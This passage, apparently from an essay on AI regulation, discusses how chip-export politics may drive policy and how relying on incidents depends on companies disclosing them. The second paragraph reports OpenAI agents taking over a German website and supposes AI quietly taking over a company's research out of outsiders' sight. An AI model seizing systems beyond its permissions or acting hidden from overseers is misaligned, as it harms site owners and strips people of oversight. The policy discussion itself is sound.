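Events unrelated to how AI behaves can have just as much influence. In early December, Congress was preoccupied with a controversy over Nvidia, and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the hearings also made AI regulation seem more urgent. Advocates of nonproliferation had wanted tighter control of chips for years, and the controversy may help their cause more than any scenario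 did.

Relying on incidents also means relying on companies to disclose them. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a German website in May, and that OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks before the public did. In that case, the website's owner might at least have noticed. If a company quietly let AI take over its research, no outsider would find a damaged website or a stolen password, and legislators waiting for an incident might not hear about it until the company chose to tell them.
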